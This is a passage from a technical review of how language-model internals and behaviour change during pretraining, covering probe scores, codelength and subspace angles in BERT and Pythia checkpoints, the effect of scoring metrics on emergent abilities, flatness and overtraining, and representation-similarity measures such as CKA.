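| Steps | 2 million | 143,000 |
| Tasks | 9 | 7 |
| Part-of-speech F1 | Converges by about step 10,000 | Settles at about step 10,000 |
| Part-of-speech codelength | Still falling after step 10,000 | Settles at about step 10,000 |
| Coreference codelength | Keeps falling while F1 gains little | Settles at about step 10,000 |
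| Subspace angle at the end | 5 to 20 degrees | About 20 degrees |
| Angle and learning rate | Do not strictly match | Roughly match |

The Pythia results reproduce the early rise in F1 and the continued turning of the subspaces after it, but not the continued compression of parts of speech or coreference. Van der Wal and colleagues did not include question answering or inference, so we cannot compare results for those tasks.

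The amount of training text might explain why Pythia's codelength settled sooner. A Pythia model has trained on about 21 billion tokens by step 10,000, whereas BERT trains on only about 27 billion in its full run. Pythia's codelength at step 10,000 may therefore already include gains that BERT made much later. But F1 levelled off at around step 10,000 in both families, even though Pythia had trained on more than 150 times as much text by then. If the amount of text alone determined when F1 levelled off, Pythia's should have done so at a much earlier step.

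The difference could also be smaller than it sounds, because both teams describe the shape of their codelength curves without giving a figure for the change after step 10,000. A slow decline in Pythia could look like a plateau, particularly since its runs continue for only 133,000 more steps, compared with almost two million for BERT. Even so, the Pythia study covers 50 runs and five model sizes, and some sign of late compression should have been visible if it were a general feature of pretraining. The evidence for late compression comes mainly from a single BERT design.

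Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the curves of different model sizes correlate at 0.94 or more for all three measures, and concluded that small models are a good guide to larger ones. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that rise steeply over the same steps and then flatten will correlate strongly, even if they differ in the small late changes at issue here.

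### Changes in answers and weights

Van der Wal and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured agreement between sets of answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for two models choosing at random among four options, an actual agreement of 62.5% gives a kappa of 0.5.

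Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that the peak is an artefact of nearly untrained models choosing the same wrong answers. Agreement between a checkpoint and the final checkpoint of the same run reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then rose until the end. After F1 and codelength had settled, each run therefore kept moving towards its own final answers but no closer to those of other runs.

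Output probabilities vary more between seeds than chosen answers do. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between runs. The runs started with nearly uniform probabilities, converged sharply, diverged sharply and then slowly converged again. In this last phase, larger models converged faster, while smaller ones never converged again.

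The statistics of the weights also kept changing. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with 14 numbers, such as the average size and spread of its weights, and used a hidden Markov model to divide each run into stages. The last change of stage came on average between steps 94,000 and 114,000, depending on the model's size, long after the probe scores had settled. But the researchers chose five stages in advance, and the method could also divide a slow, steady drift into stages. The stages were more useful for detecting failure, because the two 410-million-parameter runs that ended with poor accuracy departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

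Early in training, van der Wal and colleagues' probes improved before the models did well on the gender-agreement test. But none of the seven probes predicts gender agreement, so the probes and the test measure different kinds of knowledge.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They also tested whether the model preferred sentences in which the verb agreed with its subject. The probe's selectivity rose fastest at around step 300, and the model's accuracy at around step 1,400. But a classifier given only the last word before the verb was 85% accurate, and the probe did not outperform it until roughly step 1,000. Some of the probe's early lead may therefore reflect simple cues from nearby words, not the agreement rule.

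### Probes in larger models

The BERT experiment is hard to repeat in larger models partly because the available checkpoints often start too late. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tried some larger models, probe scores had already converged at the earliest checkpoint. The first available checkpoint of Apertus, a newer open model, comes after 210 billion tokens, ten times as many as Pythia reads in 10,000 steps. According to *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026), the linguistic roles of Apertus's layers have already formed by that checkpoint and remain broadly stable afterwards.

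Three studies from 2025 and 2026 have nevertheless tracked probe scores during the training of models with a billion or more parameters. None of them measured codelength, so they do not show whether compression continues, but they show other measures changing after a probe score has levelled off.

In the largest models, the result depends on the property being probed. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, which have about seven billion parameters each. Probes for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense, were already accurate at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly. Probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", tended to lose accuracy during training while their selectivity gradually rose, so accuracy on the random control labels must have fallen even more. One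 explanation is that the representations were losing detail about exactly which word was in the input, which makes both kinds of label harder to memorise.

A late change in another model, OLMo-2 1B, turned out to be mostly a matter of scale. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed the model for the difference between morally loaded sentences and neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and then barely changed up to step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise had to be added to the representations to bring accuracy below 60%. That amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over the same period, so the distinction seemed to be becoming more fragile.

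But the numbers in the vectors differ greatly in size across layers and checkpoints, and the same noise does more damage to small numbers than to large ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same average size, the tolerated noise rose only from 13.8 to 15.0, so most of the apparent late change had come from the size of the numbers.

A probe trained on a harder task, telling apart cases such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them, also levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson tested it on a type of sentence missing from the probe's training data, and its accuracy reached about 82% by step 9,000 and then held steady. However, these checkpoints cover only the first 76 billion of the roughly 2.2 trillion tokens used to train the finished model.

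Wang and colleagues asked whether the training signal still acts on a task's subspace after the probe score has settled. They studied 12 tasks in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, using 19 checkpoints of each. They took the gradient of the next-token loss, which is the direction in which a small change to a representation would increase the loss fastest, and calculated how much of its squared length lay within the subspace that a probe uses.

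In Pythia-410M, for example, the part-of-speech subspace has 15 of the 1,024 dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would contain about 1.5% of the training signal on average. If the part-of-speech subspace contained 6%, the signal would be about four times as concentrated there as chance predicts, which is 2 on the study's base-2 logarithmic scale. Wang and colleagues then subtracted the value for a control task with random labels.

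For parts of speech in Pythia-1B, this measure peaked early and then declined but stayed above zero. The loss therefore remained sensitive to these directions after the probe score levelled off, though less than before. For word frequency, the measure peaked early, dropped and then rose again late in training. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some continued to fluctuate after the probe's selectivity stabilised. Wang and colleagues warn that the measure describes the direction of the gradient and should not be taken as evidence that the model uses the concept.

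Other researchers have looked for changes without choosing a list of labels first. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained networks called crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time to find features the checkpoints share. They saw linguistic features appear, persist and disappear during pretraining. They also estimated when each feature began to affect the model's task performance, a causal effect that codelength and subspace angles can't measure.

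## Does a flat task score mean that behaviour has settled?

A flat task score may only mean that the score is too coarse to show what is still changing. Researchers can often test this without looking inside the model, because its output probabilities contain more detail than its answers.

Suppose two checkpoints of a model take the same test of two-choice questions. The earlier checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on every question, and the later one gives it 0.95.

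| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model picks the more probable answer | 100% | 100% |
| Expected accuracy if it draws answers at random according to its probabilities | 55% | 95% |
| Squared error (1 minus the probability of the right answer, squared) | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |
| Bits per right answer | 0.86 | 0.07 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test usually means the first row, which is flat because any probability above 0.5 for the right answer counts as correct. But chatbots often pick their words at random, as in the second row, and a user would notice the difference between 45 mistakes in 100 and 5. The threshold can also hide a difference between true and false statements in yes/no questions. If a model gives "yes" a probability above 0.5 for every statement, its answers are all "yes", even if that probability is higher for the true ones.

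### Why a score stops rising

In the example, accuracy had reached its ceiling. Real tests often have a lower ceiling because some of their labels are wrong. If 5% of the labels in a two-answer test are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%. A model's score also falls when it learns the right answer to a mislabelled question.

Wrong labels can also make a continuous measure get worse as the model improves. On that test, a model that gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer that is actually correct has an average loss of 0.29 bits per label. If it raises that probability to 0.999, the average loss rises to 0.50 bits, because each wrong label now adds about 10 bits to the total.

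Averages can also hide changes. BERT's F1 on nouns kept rising after its F1 on most other word classes had levelled off, and each Pythia run's answers kept getting closer to those it gave at the end of training, while accuracy fell in most model sizes.

Finally, noise can hide a slow gain. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. Two late checkpoints could therefore differ by a percentage point in either direction without any lasting change in the model.

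### The argument about emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about such effects when comparing models of different sizes. Some abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, seemed absent in small models and seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. These became known as emergent abilities. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

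Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.03% to 1%, which looks flat on a graph. A rise in p from 0.55 to 0.95 takes the score from 5% to 77%, which looks like a jump. The expected number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p), falls steadily as p rises.

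Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement with model size was smooth. When they added test questions, even the smallest models turned out to be better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, relied on one of two metrics: whether the output matched the target exactly, or whether the right option had the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps under the second metric disappeared when they used squared error instead.

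Later work found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed checkpoints during training and tested them on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and squared error all started to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

A continuous metric can still miss early learning. If a researcher compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D, a model that has not learned to match letters to answers may give each letter about 0.25, however much it has learned about the subject.

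*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks with jumps under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence in BIG-Bench. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the task's emergence score would fall below their threshold, despite the obvious jump.

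A score averaged over seeds could also improve smoothly even if no single run does. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) took small models that had learned addition and tested them on longer numbers. Results from different seeds fell into two clusters, even under a continuous error measure, so a smooth average could come from a growing share of successful runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

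Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to check a flat curve, but it doesn't show that the model is steadily improving. The researcher has to plot the finer measure to find out.

### Smoother measures of pretraining

Heineman and colleagues compared the usual scores on 30 benchmarks with bits per byte, which falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each measure. The signal is the largest difference between any two models trained with a similar amount of computation, and the noise is the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints of a run. They divided both by the average score to make measures in different units comparable.

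They then tested whether a better ratio helps developers choose training data. Developers often train small models on several collections of text and choose the collection that produces the best model. The last two columns below show the percentage of pairs of collections that models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as models with a billion parameters, where random guessing would give 50%.

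| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same ranking, usual score | Same ranking, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

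The gain is largest on tasks that small models can hardly do. For MATH, the usual score was almost useless for choosing between collections, while bits per byte ranked nine in ten pairs correctly.

Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints is simpler and also helps. When Heineman and colleagues compared unfinished runs, a moving average predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint's score at almost any point in training.

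They also suggest that a low signal-to-noise ratio may be a sign that a test is badly labelled. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of questions, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so about seven would be expected there by chance, which makes this weak evidence of a link.

Bits per byte has its own limits. It measures the probability of one written answer, so it can improve because the model has learned how such answers are usually worded. It also made some predictions less accurate. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's score on SQuAD, a reading test, the error was 7.6% with the usual score and 27.8% with bits per byte.

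### Equal loss, different usefulness

Pretraining loss is continuous and averaged over many tokens, so it avoids most of these problems. But it can also level off while a model is still becoming more useful for other tasks.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. After the loss levelled off, further training raised accuracy on a separate classification task by 1.6 points for models trained on text from a random grammar and by 4.0 points for models trained on text from a simpler statistical model. These scores came from classifiers trained on the models' representations, not from the models' own answers.

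They also trained a model with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks without raising its loss. As a third comparison, they gave a linear probe the true word probabilities instead of a model's representations. The tasks were to identify hidden symbols in the grammar.

| What the probe received | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
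| Representations from normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Representations from the damaging objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The correct word probabilities | 3.196 (the minimum) | 71.2% | 39.7% |

All three are within about 0.01 of the lowest possible loss, so they predict nearly the same words with nearly the same probabilities. A finer measure of those predictions would show little difference between them. The probe scores differ because different representations of the grammar can produce the same predictions.

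Liu and colleagues connect the difference to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measured it with the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature of the loss along every weight, so a lower trace means a flatter model. On a third task, the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the damaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. They also proved that random variation between batches pushes a model towards flatter solutions after its loss has reached the minimum. The proof covers plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate, but the experiments used AdamW, which is more complicated.

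Two later studies complicate this explanation. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with equal loss and found that a similar measure of flatness did not reliably predict which would do better. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a property other than flatness. They altered the training algorithm to find weights close to the best weights for each source of training text separately.

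They tested this on models with about three billion parameters, using ordinary text. Their model and the standard one had nearly the same loss (1.602 and 1.606), but theirs scored 59% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the standard model scored 44%. This difference appears in the models' answers, so a researcher could find it without a probe.

The same study shows that a better continuous score, such as a lower task loss, doesn't guarantee more correct answers. In a smaller pair of models, both scored 13% on MATH, although the new training method reduced the loss on it from 1.204 to 1.176. In the larger pair, the method reduced the loss on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 2.005 to 1.981, but accuracy dropped from 32.8% to 29.6%.

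### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Benchmark scores can also keep rising while further pretraining makes a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model improved on every benchmark they tried until the last checkpoint, at three trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, that checkpoint did 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and 2% worse on ARC than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. Overall, it was about as good as a model fine-tuned after 1.5 trillion tokens. Models with seven billion parameters did not show this decline within three trillion tokens.

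The OLMo checkpoints differed in both learning rate and training length, because the rate falls during a run. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, for different lengths of time and reduced the learning rate to zero in each. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of longer training.

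Their mathematical analysis of a simple linear network suggests why. The network learns strong patterns first and weaker ones later, and noise disturbs each pattern it learns. Eventually, the noise in a newly learned pattern harms the predictions more than the pattern improves them.

The learning rate may still matter more than the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then fell. The models' sensitivity to noise in the weights was flat during the constant period and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. From that point, fine-tuning also made one of them, SmolLM3-3B, lose more of its earlier abilities. The angle between its main directions of representation before and after fine-tuning, which had been steady, rose too. Rofin and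 colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove causation. The controlled experiment by Springer and colleagues doesn't separate the effects of learning rate and token count either, because its longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested flatness more directly by training models with SAM, a method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly. They trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on code. Among models that learned the code equally well, fine-tuning raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.5 after standard training but by only 0.1 after SAM. SAM also reduced forgetting among models with the same pretraining loss. In OLMo-2-1B, using SAM for a final 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting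 by 31% after fine-tuning on maths.

The evidence that flatness matters is therefore stronger for how well a pretrained model withstands later changes than for how well a fine-tuned model performs. Flatness may also explain why longer training helped in one study and harmed in the other. Liu and colleagues' models became flatter after their loss reached its minimum. Springer and colleagues point out that models trained on web text rarely reach that minimum, and the ones Rofin and colleagues measured became less flat as the learning rate fell.

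### Which disagreements could a finer measure explain?

Before concluding that a model's internals and behaviour disagree, a researcher should plot the probability the model gives to the correct answers at the same checkpoints, and average neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise. If that curve moves with the internal measure, the disagreement is between the task score and the probability, which are both measures of behaviour. Testing the model after fine-tuning is a separate matter, because fine-tuning changes the model.

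For BERT's part-of-speech labels, the average log-probability that the probe gives to the correct labels on new sentences could explain at least some of the disagreement between F1 and codelength. It would show whether the probe was still becoming more certain of those labels or the compression came only from a simpler probe. Testing BERT's own behaviour would require a separate measurement, such as hiding a word and adding up the probability that BERT gives to all words of the right class.

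A threshold might also explain part of the gap between early probes and grammar tests in Pythia. If the ungrammatical sentence in a pair starts out 64 times as probable as the grammatical one and ends up twice as probable, the model has moved most of the way towards the right answer, but its score on that pair is still zero. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences would show this progress.

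Finer scores are less likely to explain the turning of the task subspaces, which continued in the smallest Pythia models even when F1 and codelength got worse. They also couldn't explain much of the difference in probe accuracy that Liu and colleagues found on artificial text, because the models' outputs were already close to the best possible.

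## Can representations change without new learning?

Representations can change without new learning. Training can rotate all of a network's representations and adjust its later layers to match, which moves every probe direction but leaves the outputs the same. A large subspace angle is therefore not by itself evidence of learning. Other internal changes, including a fall in codelength, are harder to explain by rotation.

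### Turning the whole space

Suppose a layer gives "like" the vector (2, 1) when it is a verb and (−2, 1) when it is a preposition. A probe and the next layer can both use the weights (1, 0) to tell the two uses apart by the first number. Now suppose we rotate every vector by 90 degrees and rotate the next layer's weights with them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "like" as a verb | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
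| "like" as a preposition | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Weights of the next layer and of a fresh probe | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Scores for verb and preposition | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

The next layer computes the same scores as before, so the model's output doesn't change. A new probe is as accurate as the old one, but the angle between them is 90 degrees. The old probe fails on the new vectors because it gives both a score of −1.

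If an invertible matrix Q turns each hidden vector h into Qh, the network's output stays the same as long as the next layer's weights change from W to WQ⁻¹, because WQ⁻¹Qh = Wh. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied such changes in small networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They randomly moved the weights of two-layer linear networks among settings that all give the same output, and a decoder trained on the original hidden representations soon failed. They also took a network that recognises handwritten digits and altered its hidden representations of 1,024 images until the numbers, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

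Braun and colleagues found one condition that limits this freedom. If a linear network must be as robust as possible to random noise in its weights, the training data determine how similar any two hidden vectors are. But the whole set of vectors can still rotate, so the subspace angle could take any value.

BERT and Pythia are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running vector. A rotation therefore has to be applied to every weight matrix that reads from that vector or writes to it. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses such rotations to shrink models. It works directly on models that divide each vector by its length between layers, because a rotation doesn't change the length. BERT and Pythia also subtract the average of the vector's numbers, which singles out one direction, so *SliceGPT* has to rewrite such models first.

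Models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), if a model keeps these factors separate from its other weights, the only exact changes it generally allows are reordering the coordinates and flipping signs. Training changes weights gradually and can't jump from one ordering to another. An exact rotation therefore doesn't realistically explain what happened inside BERT, although an approximate one could.

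Separately trained models come close to being rotations of each other. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models that had each learned a single language. The nearest vector in the other model was the matching item 0.2% of the time before any rotation, and 88.7% of the time after a single rotation of the whole space.

Continued training can also change how a model represents a distinction without removing it. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe could still distinguish reasoning from factual recall after reinforcement learning, but the direction that separated them in the model's representations had changed substantially.

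If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map, under a mild condition. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) start from this theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* and prove that it fails when the probabilities are merely close. Two models can be arbitrarily close in their average predictions while no linear map relates their final-layer representations. Two checkpoints with nearly equal outputs could therefore differ by more than a rotation.

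### What angle would chance give?

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found angles above 80 degrees between subspaces from BERT models with different seeds. To interpret those angles, we need to know the angle between unrelated subspaces.

The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is zero on average, with a root-mean-square value of 1/√768, or 0.036. Its average absolute value is 0.029, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance, because the calculation pairs off the closest directions first. For two random k-dimensional subspaces, the average squared cosine is k/768.

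| Task | Classes | Mean angle between random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 88° |
| Topic | 20 | 82° |
| Dependencies | 36 | 79° |
| Parts of speech | 51 | 77° |
| Semantic tags | 69 | 75° |

If the published angles are means, then on the last three tasks the subspaces of models with different seeds would overlap slightly less than random subspaces do. That is implausible, so either the published angles are a different statistic, such as the largest angle, or the probes use fewer directions than they have classes.

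The second explanation is plausible. Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the probabilities, so a probe for three classes needs only two directions, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out. The sparse prior in the BERT study could remove more directions. If the published number is the largest angle, a value above 80 degrees means only that at least one direction differs, which is a weak finding for a probe with 51 columns.

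The angles provide no evidence that different seeds share directions, and the probes score equally well without shared directions. But this doesn't show that directions rotate within a single run without new learning, because the seeds started from different random weights and so their directions were unrelated from the beginning.

The late changes within a run were also small compared with the angle expected by chance. At the end of BERT's training, the angle between neighbouring checkpoints was 5 to 20 degrees. A vector that turns by 20 degrees still has 94% of its length along its old direction. The late subspaces were therefore mostly stable, which leaves only the small remaining angle to explain.

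### Gaps between checkpoints and noise in the probe

Random drift is one possible cause. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, successive random turns are nearly perpendicular, so the total angle grows roughly with the square root of their number. If a direction turned randomly by 2 degrees every 1,000 steps, it would be about 17 degrees from its starting point after 70,000 steps, roughly the average gap between late BERT checkpoints. A gap of this size could therefore arise without consistent movement in any direction.

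Unequal gaps between published checkpoints also affect the early part of the Pythia curves. The gap doubles repeatedly up to step 512, so the angle between neighbouring checkpoints would rise even if the subspace turned at a constant rate. The learning rate rises over the same steps, so larger weight updates may explain part of the pattern.

The other possible cause is the probe, because two probes fitted to the same checkpoint will differ if they use different seeds or different samples of labelled sentences. The angle between those two probes is the noise floor, and only a larger angle between probes fitted to different checkpoints is evidence that the model has changed. Neither Müller-Eberstein and colleagues nor van der Wal and colleagues report this floor.

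The direction a probe finds can change a lot with its training data, even when the model stays the same. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes 150 probes on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 for one model and 0.84 for the other, or angles of 35 and 33 degrees.

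The researchers also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Its least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.99, which is an angle of about 8 degrees. A trained probe is less stable because it also uses some dimensions to cancel noise in others, and the best way to cancel that noise depends on the examples.

Late in training, the floor for BERT must be lower than 33 degrees, because the published angles are only 5 to 20 degrees and already include any refitting noise. The part-of-speech probes also had a large training set, which should make them more stable. But the late angles could still be mostly noise. A researcher could check by refitting each probe on a new sample, or by comparing pairs of checkpoints separated by different numbers of steps. Refitting noise adds the same amount whether two checkpoints are 10,000 or 500,000 steps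 apart, while real drift grows with the distance.

A measure that gives some directions more weight than others would also help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a cosine that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. The researchers used this cosine and the ordinary one to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of true and false statement would work on another. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in the results, and the weighted one explained 98%.

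### Networks with the same accuracy and different histories

A rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged. Some measures ignore rotations for this reason, and the most widely used is centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, a researcher runs the same inputs through two networks and subtracts the average vector from each set of representations. For each network, the researcher then tabulates the inner product of every pair of vectors, which measures how similar the network's representations of those two inputs are. If the tables are K and L, then

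CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers, and it is 1 if they have the same pattern. In the example with "like", the rotation leaves the inner product of the two vectors at −3. A rotation can therefore change the subspace angle by 90 degrees while CKA stays at 1.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used CKA to test whether networks with different training histories develop similar representations once they perform equally well. Each pair of small handwritten-digit classifiers started from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

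In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by 0.139 on average, measured as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers. In a separate test with five pairs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 updates of shared training, so it showed no sign of disappearing.

Mutlu then trained fresh linear probes on the frozen networks from all 20 pairs. The table shows how much more accurate the probes were on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first.

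| Labelled examples per digit | Average advantage (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | −0.03 to 2.04 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.07 to 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | −0.09 to 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.24 |

With 500 examples per digit, the two kinds of network were equivalent within the half-point margin Mutlu had set. With 50, they differed slightly, and the difference remained at about half a point when Mutlu repeated the test with five probe seeds. The representations contained roughly the same information about the digits, but one may have been slightly easier to learn from.

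The matched pairs of networks also gave different answers for about 3% of images. After 10,000 shared updates, the two groups had average error rates of 1.4% and 1.5% and disagreed on 2.7% of images. If these figures cover the same images, the networks could have disagreed on at most 2.9%, the sum of their error rates, so they made nearly all their mistakes on different images. Someone could have found this difference without any internal measure by comparing the networks' individual answers, though not by comparing their accuracy.

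The experiment shows that equally accurate networks can have different representations, and that the difference can be more than a rotation. It doesn't show how much the order of the tasks mattered, because Mutlu didn't compare pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. Those pairs might also have ended up with different representations. The networks had only two convolutional layers followed by one hidden layer, so the size of the effect may be very different in a language model.

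### Do similarity measures track function?

A measure that is unaffected by rotations could still respond to changes that make no difference to what a network can do, or fail to detect changes that do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested CKA, orthogonal Procrustes distance and PWCCA for both problems. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of vectors after one is rotated as close as possible to the other. PWCCA finds the directions in two networks whose values are most strongly correlated, and is unaffected by stretching as well as rotation.

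They collected groups of networks or layers, measured how far each was from the best performer in its group, and checked whether the more distant ones also differed more in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, which are 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
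| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Number of dimensions deleted and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | The model's answers to misleading inference questions | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | The model's answers to questions with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | The model's answers to questions with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

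All three measures worked well when the differences were large, such as between an early and a late layer, but poorly on models that differed only in their seeds. Late checkpoints from one run also differ only slightly, so the high correlations at the top of the table probably don't show how well the measures work on them.

Each measure also had its own weakness. PWCCA rated the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds as less similar to each other than the seventh layer was to any other layer in the same model. To test CKA, Ding and colleagues deleted dimensions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the vectors varied least. CKA changed no more than it would between seeds until they had removed 97% of the dimensions. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). A stable CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that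 a model has kept what it learned.

Later work has not found a measure that works in every setting. *ReSi* (2024) extended these tests to images, language and graphs, with ten seeds for each type of network. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) compared new measures with 24 existing ones on both sets of tests, and still describes the performance of such measures as very dependent on the task.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) explains that if a simple map can reconstruct each of two representations from the other, any task that can be done with one can also be done with the other. The reverse isn't true, because two networks can keep the same information about a task but discard different details of the input.

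One study tested 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers by training a small connecting layer to feed one network's representations into the rest of the other network. Accuracy was almost always preserved when the representations were very similar, but it was often preserved when they were very different too. The study included no transformers and compared no checkpoints from a single run, but its logic still applies to training. A representation that has not changed has lost nothing, but a change does not necessarily mean that the model has learned something.

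### Which changes survive the objection?

A rotation could explain the late turning of BERT's subspaces, but it would not easily explain the continued compression or the shifts between layers. Without a noise floor, it is also unclear how much of the late turning was a change in the model rather than measurement noise.

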